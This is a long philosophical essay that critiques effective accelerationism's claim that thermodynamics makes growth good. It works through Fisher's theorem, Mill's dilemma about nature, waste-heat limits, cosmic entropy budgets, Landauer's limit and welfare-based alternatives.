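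The most persuasive part of the manifesto is its case against central control. Planners see only part of what is going on and rely on models simple enough for people to understand, while small errors grow quickly in a chaotic system. If the people at the top are corrupt or mistaken, everyone below them suffers. Verdon illustrates the point with quantum computers, whose designers spread information over many parts so that a fault in one does not destroy it. Friedrich Hayek made a similar case for markets in the 1940s, arguing that no planner could collect the knowledge scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. He did not rely on thermodynamics, and readers can accept the case while rejecting steps 1 to 7. The case concerns who should decide, and people who decide separately may still want to go slowly.

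### What is supposed to grow

The quantity that the universe supposedly favours changes as the argument proceeds.

| Stage of the argument | What increases |
|---|---|
| The futures that physics favours | Free energy captured and entropy produced |
| Life and evolution | The number of copies, and how fast they use free energy |
| Intelligence | The ability to find and acquire resources |
| Capitalism | The size of civilisation, and the resources that maintain it |
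| The "will of the universe" | Free energy converted to "utility" |

In step 2, matter converts free energy to entropy. When Verdon and bayeslord later introduce the will of the universe, they describe civilisations as converting free energy to utility instead. But ten kilowatt-hours of electricity produce as much entropy in a heater in an empty house as in a dialysis machine, so a law that predicted more entropy would not predict more utility.

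Energy use and what people get from it sometimes even move in opposite directions. Replacing an old 60-watt bulb with a 9-watt LED gives the same light and cuts dissipation by 85 per cent. A chip that does twice as many calculations per joule makes more intelligence possible with the same energy.

Verdon and bayeslord never define "utility". If it means whatever serves people's wants or interests, their argument relies on a premise about welfare, and their view is closer to longtermism than they suggest. If it means whatever helps civilisation to grow, then the claim that growing civilisations produce more utility is true by definition and gives nobody a reason to want growth.

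Effective accelerationists could reply that over the past two centuries, as people have used far more energy, they have also become more numerous, better educated and longer-lived. Energy use is therefore a fair rough guide to how well an industrialising country is doing. But this correlation comes from economies in which people decided what the energy was for, so it is a poor guide to an economy in which people no longer make that decision.

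### Fisher's theorem

Verdon and bayeslord support variety and competition by citing the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In their version, a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to its variance in fitness. They infer that "maintaining variance is key to maintaining adaptability".

This holds in the simplest case. Suppose half the bacteria in a flask leave 1.2 surviving descendants each per generation, and the other half leave 0.8. Average fitness is 1, and the variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is 0.04. In the next generation the faster type makes up 60 per cent of the population, and average fitness is 1.04, an increase exactly equal to the variance.

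But the theorem concerns variance *in fitness*. If the flask held a hundred differently coloured strains that all reproduced equally fast, selection would improve nothing. Even variance in fitness is not always enough. According to *The causal meaning of Fisher's average effect* (2013), the theorem equates the *additive genetic* variance in fitness with the part of the increase in mean fitness due solely to selection changing gene frequencies. Additive genetic variance is the variance we can account for by adding up the average effects of single genes.

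To see the difference, suppose a gene has two equally common forms. Animals with one copy of each have a fitness of 1, and animals with two copies of the same form have a fitness of 0.8. If they mate at random, half the animals have one of each, so average fitness is 0.9 and the variance is 0.01. But neither form does better, so the survivors carry both in equal numbers, their offspring have the same mix as before, and average fitness stays at 0.9. The additive variance is zero. In sexual species, parents pass on genes rather than whole combinations of genes, and *Statistical Genetics and Evolution of Quantitative Traits* (2011) explains that the resulting uncertainty about the offspring limits selection to the additive part of the variance.

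The theorem also leaves out much of what happens to a population. Steven Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, writes the total change in average fitness, for the simplest kind of inheritance, as

Δ*w̄* = Σ *b*ᵢ Δ*p*ᵢ + Σ *p*ᵢ′ Δ*b*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is how common a gene is now, *p*ᵢ′ is how common it is in the next generation, and *b*ᵢ is its average effect on fitness. Fisher's theorem is about the first sum, in which genes become more or less common while their effects stay fixed. The second sum covers every change in those effects, whether from the weather, other genes or competitors.

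Fisher expected the two sums roughly to cancel. A tree that grows taller than its neighbours gets more light, but it loses this advantage once they have all grown taller. He called this kind of loss "deterioration of the environment", and he reasoned that average fitness must stay close to the level at which a population just replaces itself, because no population can grow forever. Frank (2011) points out in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* that Fisher said he had never written about average fitness and how it changes. Verdon and bayeslord misread the theorem in the same way as nearly every biologist did until George Price reinterpreted it in 1972. Fisher also thought that any improvement left over after the deterioration would mostly go into a larger population, which sounds more like e/acc, but he offered no law of steady progress.

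The theorem could apply to companies if they pass on their traits and we can count their successors. Frank derives it from the ordinary rule for how a product changes when both of its factors change, and he shows that economists use the same algebra to analyse wage gaps. But because the algebra is so general, the theorem can't be an argument for markets over planning. A wheat breeder who decides which plants may reproduce is a central planner, and selective breeding depends on additive variance as much as natural selection does.

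Selection also uses up variance. The slower bacteria in the flask eventually disappear, and then improvement stops. If somebody preserved the variance by holding each type at half the population, average fitness would stay at 1 forever. Verdon and bayeslord presumably want a steady supply of new variants instead, and their case for letting people experiment is good where failures stay small. But Fisher's theorem doesn't justify treating a restaurant, whose failure mostly hurts its owners and staff, like a laboratory that may hurt everybody if it lets a new virus escape.

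### A forecast, a piece of advice and a judgment

The "will of the universe" can be read in three ways, which correspond to Verdon's claims about tendency, prudence and goodness. It can be a forecast that growth will prevail, advice to support growth because it will prevail, or a judgment that growth is good.

Verdon predicted from physical principles on the Lex Fridman Podcast that we will converge on "whatever configuration of matter or information leads to maximal growth". The manifesto contains the same forecast about minds, describing higher intelligence as "naturally statistically favored". Someone could accept this forecast and still dread the future it describes. Verdon doesn't think the outcome is fixed, and he started the movement partly to spread optimism. He calls pessimism "hyperstitious", meaning that people who believe in a bad future make it more likely.

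Verdon is sceptical of other people's forecasts. He declines to estimate the chance that AI will kill most people, because the world is chaotic and small uncertainties grow exponentially. Yet he thinks he can expect growth on the basis of the laws of physics. These positions are consistent, since physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without being able to follow a single molecule. But nobody can do the equivalent calculation for a planet using England's formula, and until somebody can, chaos is as much a problem for Verdon's forecast as for the pessimists'.

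He gives this advice in the same answer as the forecast, saying that we can join the acceleration or "get left behind" and go back to living in the forest. Most of his opponents want neither. A country whose economy grows by 2 per cent a year instead of 4 is still growing, and one that delays a single technology to test it does not go back to living in the forest. Whether a slower country loses out depends on its rivals and on what the technology does.

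He puts the advice more abstractly when he says we should maximise our "mutual information with the future". Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another, so he seems to mean that we should come to resemble whatever is going to exist. If Huxley's lichens were going to dominate the future, he would be advising us to become more like lichen. But mutual information is symmetrical, so we could raise it just as well by making the future resemble us, for instance by building institutions that preserve what we care about, as many longtermists want to do.

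Verdon tells Fridman that his "core thesis" is that the process which produced us "is good and we should keep it going". His reasons are that the process brought us here, that it is beautiful and may lead to beauty we can't yet imagine, and that consciousness is precious and has to spread to survive. He also speaks of a responsibility to the future humans whom a larger civilisation could support.

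A longtermist could have given the last of these reasons word for word. The appeal to our origins is weaker, because a process that has benefited us may not continue to, and the same process also produced smallpox. Verdon may still be right that more growth would be good, but the evidence would have to come from growth's effects on people and other conscious beings, which thermodynamics doesn't measure.

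### Gravity, cancer and other tendencies

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* answers Verdon's comparison with gravity. A person thrown out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to fall, so if we can choose whether to grow, the universe's preference for growth can't be very strong. The comparison also works against Verdon because, if thermodynamics governs everything, it governs regulators too, and a government that shuts down a data centre is still obeying the laws of physics.

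The philosopher John Stuart Mill put the general problem as a dilemma in *On Nature* (1874). If "nature" means everything that happens and its causes, we follow nature whatever we do, so telling us to follow it is useless. If it means what happens without human interference, following it is irrational, because the point of acting is to improve on what would otherwise happen.

Verdon's best reply is that he is describing odds, which leave us free to act but make some actions much easier than others. That is a good reason to study a tendency, and sometimes a reason to go along with it, as engineers do with gravity when they run an aqueduct downhill. But the engineers had already decided where they wanted the water, and they would need a pump to work against gravity if the town stood on a hill.

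A defender of e/acc can answer the example of the doctor who defers to a cancer by saying that a tumour soon dies with its host, whereas a society that cures cancer can go on growing. But this answer makes treatment depend on how much the patient contributes to growth. Suppose she is ninety and her treatment costs as much as training an engineer. If growth is the goal, the money should go to training the engineer. Some doctors at a hospital with a limited budget would also decide not to treat her, but they would do so to help other patients. A defender of e/acc who finds the growth-based answer too harsh must be relying on some value other than growth.

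A strong tendency can also be terrible. Mill observed that most of the things for which people are hanged or imprisoned are "nature's every-day performances", beginning with killing. Smallpox spread exponentially among people without immunity, and that was the reason to fight it. An accelerationist may answer that growth differs from smallpox because its results have been good. That is the right sort of answer, but anyone who gives it is judging growth by its results and no longer needs to appeal to the will of the universe.

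### Values that lose

Accelerationists have a stronger defence, which starts from natural selection. People pass on their values, and some values spread better than others. Verdon describes culture similarly, telling Fridman that it is almost like code, which people copy and alter while subcultures compete for attention. A society that values growth gains people, wealth and weapons, and one that doesn't will eventually lose ground to it. In the long run, only values that favour growth will remain. If this is right, nobody has to prove that growth is good.

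The Shakers, for example, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and have only a few today. A Shaker who foresaw the decline would have learned something important about the future of her church, but not that celibacy was wrong. If she thought God required it, the forecast would have given her no reason to change her mind.

Selection also may not favour the values accelerationists have in mind. The Amish restrict their use of cars and mains electricity, have large families and double in number about every twenty years. Most rich countries use a great deal of energy but have too few births to maintain their populations. If this went on for centuries, selection would favour the Amish over the people of those countries. A defender can fairly reply that the Amish live under the protection of a rich and heavily armed country. But that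 would still mean a group can thrive without leading in energy use, provided that a stronger group tolerates it.

The forecast does give people who want their values to last a practical reason to support growth. A country that cares about its language or its free press must be strong enough to protect them, which may require industry, an army and advanced technology. This is a reason to grow enough for that purpose, but not to grow as fast as possible unless rivals would destroy a country that devoted any resources to other goals. Land's argument also required competition this extreme.

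If competition were that fierce, joining it would mean giving up what she hoped to protect, so she would have more reason to restrain it than to join. Governments have sometimes restrained competition. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although any one country could have profited by continuing to sell them. Many such agreements fail, and one about AI might be much harder to enforce. But the forecast that values that favor growth will displace all others depends on every such agreement eventually failing.

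The defence also supports the values of whoever wins. The LessWrong essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out that the best possible replicator might be a mindless paperclip maker rather than us. If losing showed that a value was mistaken, the paperclip maker's victory would show that we were wrong to value anything but paperclips. Hardly anyone would accept that, and Verdon, who speaks of the preciousness of consciousness, would not either. So the defence makes a prediction and gives people who already want something to survive a reason to be strong, but it gives them no reason to want growth for its own sake.

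### An imperative with a speed limit

The belief that physics makes growth necessary has persisted since the manifesto. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) describe the growth of complex systems as one of the "innate, physical imperatives of the universe". They argue that open systems evolve to maximise the flow and dissipation of energy, that intelligence is the latest means of doing so, and that halting its development would contradict the nature of life. The premise about open systems is a version of the maximum entropy production principle, which fails for a pair of resistors and has no agreed derivation.

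Unlike Verdon and bayeslord, they worry about where the heat will go. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Solar and wind power mostly redirect energy that would have become heat anyway, but fossil and nuclear fuels add new heat. Moving data centres into orbit would keep their heat away from the Earth, but a vacuum insulates well, so a large cluster would need radiators covering several square kilometres. It would also have to run long enough to offset the heat released by its launch.

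Zhu and Zhu summarise the position on Earth in an equation:

*E*_total = *E*_base − *E*_opt + *E*_AI

Each term is a rate of heat output. *E*_base is today's rate, *E*_opt is the reduction from AI making the rest of the economy more efficient, and *E*_AI is the AI's own heat output. They think *E*_opt will be much larger than *E*_AI at first. For example, they estimate that computing the best routes for the world's roughly 40,000 large ships would take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours and save tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. Later, an economy run by AI would expand until its own heat outweighed the savings, as the Jevons paradox suggests.

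They then compare four paths:

- Without AI, energy use grows with the economy until it passes the most heat the Earth can shed safely, and the environment collapses.
- On the "centrist" path, people reinvest the savings in AI and growth, and total heat settles near today's level.
- On the "environmentalist" path, people keep much of the savings, and total heat stays below today's level.
- On the "accelerationist" path, people treat any unused capacity as a waste and run the planet as close to its limit as they can.

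Zhu and Zhu reject the accelerationist path because it leaves no margin for error. A superintelligent AI might calculate a safety margin, but only from dangers it already knew about, so a solar flare or an unexpected change in the climate could still push the system past its limits. They also think that strict environmentalism would leave civilisation too weak to deal with pandemics or asteroids. They recommend staying near the centrist path and never letting total heat exceed today's rate.

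They don't quantify the Earth's limit, and they probably exaggerate how near it is. The heat from human energy use now equals one six-thousandth of the sunlight the planet absorbs. If it rose to one hundredth, the Earth would warm by roughly 0.7 °C, not counting feedbacks such as melting ice. At 2 per cent growth a year, this would take about two centuries. To get there in thirty years, total energy use would have to grow by nearly 15 per cent a year. Computing has grown faster than that, but total energy use has never grown that fast for thirty years.

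In the longer run, waste heat does limit growth in energy use on Earth. If fossil or nuclear power grew by 2 per cent a year, then after about 440 years people would give off as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, and the surface would be more than 50 °C hotter. Greater efficiency could not prevent this if energy use kept growing. An accelerationist who wants exponential growth to continue for many centuries therefore has to move most of it off the planet, as Verdon and bayeslord already hope to do.

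The recommendation to cap heat output is hard to reconcile with the imperative. A policy could hold dissipation at today's level only if physics did not force open systems to maximise it. The level would then be our choice, and Zhu and Zhu choose the cap because they want civilisation to survive. They also replace energy dissipation as the thing that should grow with "intelligence density per watt", which would rise if people got the same intelligence from less energy. They could answer that the cap is temporary and lets civilisation dissipate far more in the end, since they hope it will reach Type I on the Kardashev scale. That would take more than eight thousand times the power people use now. Under their cap, nearly all of that power would have to come from sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, or be used away from Earth.

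## What each account would do with the universe's free energy

A civilisation that moved most of its industry off the Earth would escape the limit that waste heat sets there, and could eventually decide how to use whole stars. One that took e/acc's thermodynamics literally would try to produce as much entropy as possible, while another might try to produce as much welfare as possible. Both would have a use for the Sun, but the entropy-maximisers would have little reason to keep anyone alive, because they could produce far more entropy by dropping matter into black holes.

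### Where the entropy is

Egan and Lineweaver (2009), in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, added up the entropy of everything in the observable universe. The table gives their figures in units of Boltzmann's constant *k*.

| Component | Entropy (*k*) |
|---|---|
| Supermassive black holes at the centres of galaxies | 3 × 10¹⁰⁴ |
| Black holes left by dead stars | 6 × 10⁹⁷ |
| Photons, mostly left over from the Big Bang | 5 × 10⁸⁹ |
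| Neutrinos left over from the Big Bang | 5 × 10⁸⁹ |
| Dark matter | 2 × 10⁸⁸ |
| Gravitons left over from the Big Bang | 6 × 10⁸⁷ |
| Gas between stars and galaxies | 7 × 10⁸¹ |
| Stars | 1 × 10⁸¹ |

Everything other than black holes accounts for less than one part in a hundred trillion of the total. The top figure could be off by a factor of about two, which wouldn't change the ranking.

Matter packed into a black hole has a great deal of entropy, even though a gas gains entropy by spreading out. As gravity makes a cloud of matter contract, the cloud gives off heat and flings some of its material outwards, so total entropy still rises. Nobody knows how to calculate the entropy of a gravitational field in general, so Egan and Lineweaver include it only for gravitons and black holes, for which physicists have formulas.

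They separately list one larger item, the cosmic event horizon, with an entropy of 2.6 × 10¹²² *k*. Light setting out now from beyond this horizon will never reach us. Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy*, raise that figure to 3.0 × 10¹²² and still think supermassive black holes are probably the largest store of entropy inside the horizon. They also estimate the entropy of the light and heat that stars and galaxies have given off, most of it the infrared glow of warm dust, at 2 × 10⁸⁷. That is less than 1 per cent of the entropy in the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

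### The Sun's light against a black hole

The Sun shines at about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so over its lifetime of roughly ten billion years, or 3.2 × 10¹⁷ seconds, it will emit about 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) puts the mass that the Sun loses as light at 1.35 × 10²⁷ kilograms. Multiplying this by the speed of light squared gives the same energy.

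To get the most entropy out of this light, a civilisation would use it until nothing remained but heat at about 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space. Dividing heat by temperature, and then by *k* to get a pure number, gives

*Q*/*kT* = (1.2 × 10⁴⁴) / (1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 3) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁶⁶

Sunlight carries some entropy when it leaves the Sun, but the Sun's surface is so hot that subtracting that entropy changes the answer by less than 0.1 per cent.

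The entropy of a black hole is proportional to the area of its event horizon, the surface from inside which nothing can escape. For a black hole of mass *M* that isn't rotating,

*S*/*k* = 4π*GM*² / *ħc*

where *G* is the gravitational constant (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹), *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴) and *c* is the speed of light (3.00 × 10⁸), all in standard units. The Sun's mass is 1.99 × 10³⁰ kilograms. The top of the fraction then comes to 3.3 × 10⁵¹ and the bottom to 3.2 × 10⁻²⁶, so a black hole as heavy as the Sun has an entropy of about 1.05 × 10⁷⁷. That is some 36 billion times as much as a civilisation could produce from all the light the Sun will ever emit.

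The Sun is too light to collapse into a black hole by itself, but the entropy-maximisers could drop it into an existing one. A large one would be best, since a black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass. The black hole at the centre of our galaxy has about four million times the Sun's mass, and adding one more solar mass would raise its entropy by about 8 × 10⁸³. Matching the entropy from the Sun's lifetime of light would take only about seven trillion kilograms, the mass of an asteroid less than two kilometres across. Thermally, a black hole behaves like an extremely cold object, and heavier ones are colder. This one has a temperature of about 10⁻¹⁴ kelvin, so a little energy falling into it produces an enormous amount of entropy.

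Life is even worse than starlight at producing entropy. Growing a kilogram of *E. coli* produces roughly 3 × 10²⁶ units of entropy, going by the measured heat of cell division, whereas dropping a kilogram of anything into a black hole of one solar mass produces about 10⁴⁷. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* makes a similar comparison and concludes that "disappearing forever towards a gravitational singularity" is usually what maximises entropy. An entropy-maximising civilisation would still need engineers for a while to steer stars into black holes, but once they had finished, they could produce the most entropy by entering a black hole themselves.

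Cosmologists have run into the same difficulty. As Profumo and colleagues explain, Raphael Bousso and his collaborators proposed using entropy production as a stand-in for the number of observers in a universe, but left out the entropy of horizons, which would have far exceeded all the rest. *Replacing Anthropy with entropy* (2008) points out that matter falling into black holes produces vastly more entropy than any other known source. So the stand-in works only if someone first excludes the places where observers can't live, which requires knowing something about observers.

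Bostrom considers it a waste that "unused energy is being flushed down black holes", but someone whose goal was to increase entropy would consider this the best possible outcome for that energy.

### What e/acc could aim at instead

Verdon doesn't want to feed people to black holes, and his manifesto describes turning free energy into "utility". He debated Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, in *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, an episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. According to a LessWrong post, *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate*, Verdon said that e/acc was about maximising free energy rather than entropy, and Leahy asked whether its supporters should then want to "collapse the false vacuum". Some physicists think empty space may be a false vacuum, meaning that it isn't in its lowest energy state. If a bubble of a lower state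 formed, it would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

The post accused Leahy of bad faith. His question was unfair as a description of what Verdon wants, but it is a reasonable test of whether physics sets Verdon's goal, because the Crooks relation also applies to processes that kill everyone. Verdon could reply that nobody could get any work out of a collapsing vacuum. That reply is good, but it depends on what somebody can do with the energy.

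"Maximising free energy" also needs interpretation, because the universe's total stock falls whatever anyone does. An accelerationist might want to maximise the useful work that a civilisation gets out of it. Physics limits how much work a given store of free energy can yield, and a star dropped unattended into a black hole yields none. A civilisation that wanted work might still feed black holes slowly, because matter that spirals in can release between 6 and about 40 per cent of its mass as energy, compared with 0.7 per cent for hydrogen fusion. But no physical law determines which work is *useful*. Two motors that take turns raising and lowering the same weight do plenty of work, none of it useful. Maximising useful work also no longer matches England's formula, which concerns dissipated work.

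If the goal is growth in the power a civilisation uses, as on the Kardashev scale, progress can at least be measured in watts. But the Sun produces the same 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts whether or not anyone collects them. To count only the power a civilisation uses, we have to decide what counts as a civilisation, including whether a swarm of unconscious machines does. No law of physics implies that this power tends to rise, since Lotka's argument was biological.

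Complexity is closer to what many people admire in life. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* suggests a "thermodynamic GDP", which would measure the number and complexity of the transactions that extract useful work as free energy runs down. Rainforests would score well on this measure and black holes badly. But its inventor doesn't expect it to follow a simple law, so physics would no longer predict that the favoured quantity increases. Pointless activity might also score well. A commenter on the essay imagined a circle of people who take apart one another's paperclips, reassemble them and pass them on, which could produce any number of transactions.

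An accelerationist could instead keep the claim about entropy but restrict it to places like the Earth. The nearest known black hole is more than 1,500 light years away, so nothing on Earth can fall into one, and life might be among the better ways of producing entropy here. But even on Earth, life makes little difference to the total, as the example of the tree in dark soil showed. The restriction also removes the argument for spreading through the galaxy, which is where e/acc most needs it. A civilisation that spread that far, as the founders hope ours will, would come within reach of millions of black holes.

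Useful work, growth and complexity are all better goals than entropy, and an accelerationist can choose any of them for good reasons. But the goal would then be a human choice, and accelerationists would use physics as longtermists do, to work out what they can get from a star once they know what they want.

### The least energy a thought can take

Welfarists place no value on entropy itself and want to produce as little of it as possible for each good life. If computers can run conscious minds, physics limits how much thinking those minds can do per joule.

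The limit comes from forgetting. A bit of memory can be 0 or 1. If you reset it to 0 without knowing which it was, two possible states become one, and the entropy of the memory falls by *k* ln 2. Entropy must rise at least as much somewhere else. If it leaves as heat into surroundings at temperature *T*, the heat must be at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

This is Landauer's limit, named after the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, it is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 kelvin, about the temperature of deep space, it is a hundred times smaller, 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules. One joule can therefore erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits at room temperature and 3.5 × 10²² in deep space.

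At 3 kelvin, the light that the Sun emits in its lifetime could erase about 4 × 10⁶⁶ bits. If each of the 10¹⁷ operations per second that Bostrom allows for a brain erases one bit, a life of a century takes 3 × 10²⁶ erasures, and the Sun's light could support about 10⁴⁰ such lives. Between them, those lives would produce the same 2.9 × 10⁶⁶ units of entropy as the light would if it only warmed dust. (The engineering would be formidable. To lose the Sun's whole output as heat at 3 kelvin, the computer would need a surface about a light year across.)

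Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information. In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, Charles Bennett (2011) argues that a computer could in principle dissipate less energy than this limit when it carries out logically reversible steps, whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs. Such a computer might support many more lives than 10⁴⁰. But it would still have to correct errors and sometimes clear its memory, and both require erasing bits.

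### Endless thought on a few hours of sunlight

*Time without end* (Dyson, 1979) asks whether life could continue forever on a finite store of energy. Dyson assumed that consciousness depends on a mind's structure and not its material, so life could move into colder and colder bodies as the universe cooled. He also supposed that a creature at half the temperature would live half as fast but feel no different. Each thought would take half the energy and twice as long, so the creature would need only a quarter of the power.

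As such a creature cools, the heat it produces falls with the square of its temperature, but the most heat it can radiate falls with the cube. Below a certain temperature, it could not radiate heat as fast as it produced it while awake. Dyson therefore proposed that the creature hibernate, thinking for only part of the time but radiating heat all the time.

In his worked example, both the temperature of life and the share of time spent awake fall in proportion to *t*^(−3/8), where *t* is the age of the universe. Two things follow:

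- The amount of experience so far grows as *t*^(1/4). It doubles each time the universe becomes sixteen times as old, and it has no limit.
- Average power falls as *t*^(−9/8), which is just fast enough for the total energy to be finite. The civilisation would use half its store by the time the universe was 256 times its present age, and the other half would last forever.

Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity would need a total of 6 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun emits in a few hours.

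Dyson wrote before astronomers discovered in the late 1990s that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If the acceleration continues, the cosmic event horizon will give off faint radiation, and the universe will never become colder than that radiation. Krauss and Starkman (1999), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, point out that this sets a minimum energy for every thought, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts.

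Krauss and Starkman think Dyson's scheme would fail even if the universe's expansion were not accelerating. Hibernators need an alarm clock, which uses power and will eventually break. A civilisation with a finite memory also has to erase old memories to make room for new ones, or repeat the same thoughts. They conclude that conscious life cannot last forever, though it could last for an astronomically long time. Someone who holds the total view would then want to get the most welfare out of a limited store of free energy.

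### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest that we may see no aliens because they are dormant, waiting for the universe to cool so that they can do more computing with the same energy. Space is now at about 3 kelvin, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach its minimum of 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. By Landauer's limit, a joule will then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. By this reckoning, the Earth's mass, converted entirely to energy, could then power more computing than the whole observable universe could now. A patient civilisation might therefore expand quickly, secure its resources and then sleep through the warm era, which Sandberg and colleagues call aestivation, after the summer sleep of some animals.

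They expect the real gain to be smaller. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, errors come mainly from quantum effects, which further cooling doesn't reduce. Space will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years, when a joule will power some 300 million times as much computation as it does today. They also argue that the sleepers needn't put out the stars. The Sun will convert only 0.07 per cent of its mass to light, a trivial loss to anyone who can later turn the rest into energy. But a civilisation that could use only fusion would lose most of its fuel by letting the stars burn.

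*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) replies that the hypothesis misapplies Landauer's limit. Erasing memory uses up negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum, and one bit of negentropy erases one bit of memory at any temperature. The energy needed to erase a bit depends on the temperature of space only if the civilisation has to dump its entropy there, as Sandberg and colleagues assumed. But today's universe is full of matter far from equilibrium that could take up the entropy instead.

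For example, an ideal engine could run between two blocks of metal, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 100, each of which needs 1,000 joules to warm by one degree. The engine could power a machine that erases bits and puts the entropy into the blocks, until both reached 250 kelvin. The entropy of the blocks would rise by 1,000 × ln(250²/(400 × 100)), or about 446 joules per kelvin, which is enough to erase 4.7 × 10²⁵ bits. This number doesn't depend on the temperature of space, so waiting for space to cool wouldn't increase it.

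Waiting does help once a civilisation has used up all such differences and has only the contrast between its own matter and the colder sky. Bennett and colleagues show that the number of bits it can then erase is proportional to

*T*_R/*T* − 1 − ln(*T*_R/*T*)

where *T*_R is the temperature of its matter and *T* that of space. If its matter is at 10 kelvin, this is about 1.1 when space is at 3 kelvin and 992 when space is at 0.01 kelvin. A civilisation that waited would erase nearly 900 times as many bits as one that spent the difference at once. But even then it could build an empty box, trap some of the background radiation inside and use the box as another reservoir. It would have to wait only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and exhausted it.

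This is a strong objection to sleeping now, but it doesn't justify waste. Bennett and colleagues say that a civilisation that used sunlight to think and threw the heat into space at 3 kelvin, as in the sum for the Sun, would give up some of what it could have had later. They also note that computers lose energy to a kind of friction, which falls as each step takes longer, so a civilisation short of negentropy should think slowly. They admit that they left out features of the real universe, such as the thinning of the background radiation, which might affect both their argument and the one they criticise.

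### Spending, saving and setting out early

People who want entropy for its own sake have no reason to save free energy. If the universe will end in the same heat death whatever we do, they can't change the final amount of entropy and can only reach it sooner. The goal of growing a civilisation's power also favours using energy over storing it, since power is energy used per second. A civilisation that stored a vast amount of free energy but used almost none would rank near the bottom of the Kardashev scale. An accelerationist who wanted to maximise the free energy a civilisation *holds* would admire it, so "maximising free energy" could mean either using it or storing it.

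On the total view, it doesn't matter when people live, so saving energy is worthwhile whenever a joule will support more welfare later and the gain outweighs the risk of losing the store in the meantime. Even if waiting 1.4 trillion years multiplied the value of energy by 10³⁰, it would be worthwhile on average only if the chance of losing everything stayed below about one in 200 million per century. Sandberg and colleagues expect mature civilisations to be very safe, but this is a very demanding standard. A person-affecting view gives more reason to use the energy soon, because people already alive would benefit, unless they too could sleep until the universe was colder.

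Both goals nevertheless favour expanding early. The manifesto says that "most free energy lies outwards", and a longtermist can agree. The universe's expansion is carrying other galaxies out of reach, and rivals may claim what remains. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilisation whose probes travelled at half the speed of light could reach about 1,900 times the mass of a single large supercluster, and nearly 70,000 times at 99 per cent of the speed of light. Even entropy-maximisers would want to gather matter before it dispersed, since one large black hole has more entropy than the same mass in several small ones. Bennett and colleagues see the cooling of space as another reason to take control of matter early, including matter that is useless today.

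A civilisation could also expand and save free energy at the same time. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that it could do most of its computing efficiently at home while sending cheap probes, archives and "seed systems" to nearby stars.

"Early" here means early in cosmic time. At nearly the speed of light, probes leaving now could reach matter that is currently up to about 13 billion light years away. Leaving a century later would reduce that limit by about a hundred light years and lose roughly two parts in a hundred million of the reachable matter. Unless a rival is about to set out, a civilisation that wants the most from the universe's free energy would lose little by using that century to make sure it survives to launch the probes.

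## Energy or welfare as the measure of progress

If a civilisation spent a century preparing to expand, Verdon would measure its progress during that time by how much energy it used, while most longtermists would ask how well its members' lives were going. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon says that e/acc and effective altruism both want humanity to flourish but use different "loss functions", a machine learning term for the quantity that engineers train a system to minimise. He says effective altruists count hedons, or units of pleasure, with suffering as negative hedons. He objects that hedons are subjective, that people can collect them by stimulating their brains instead of doing anything useful, and that counting them leads to worrying about "shrimp farm pain".

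### Verdon's case against counting pleasure

Verdon is right that pleasure is hard to quantify, since no instrument measures it. But doctors ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10, and researchers use such ratings to find out which painkillers work. Pain is subjective only in the sense that somebody has to feel it. Whether a man with a kidney stone is in agony is a matter of fact, even if nobody else can check.

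Stimulating the brain's reward system directly is known as wireheading. In the 1950s, researchers found that rats would press a lever thousands of times to send a current into their own brains. Verdon's human examples are a brain implant and scrolling TikTok forever, which he says feel good in the short term but cause "decay and death, because you're not being productive". A hedonist can also object to pleasures that lead to death, since the dead feel no pleasure. Longtermists count the pleasures of the far future too, so they would consider it a catastrophe if a civilisation died out this way. Endless scrolling may also not be very pleasant, because people can crave things that they hardly enjoy.

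The problem for hedonists is harder if nothing decays. Suppose that machines keep everyone alive and safe for a billion years, with brain implants that keep them in bliss. A hedonist has to call this future excellent, but many people would refuse to join it, as they would Nozick's experience machine. Desire theorists can explain the refusal only if the implants leave people's desires unchanged. If a woman who wanted to understand physics now wants only the stimulation, desire theorists, unlike objective list theorists, have to explain why her old desires still count.

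Wireheading gives us a reason to doubt that pleasure is all that matters, but it doesn't support measuring progress by energy. If the machines that look after the wireheads use as much power as the civilisation they replaced, there has been no loss of progress by Verdon's measure.

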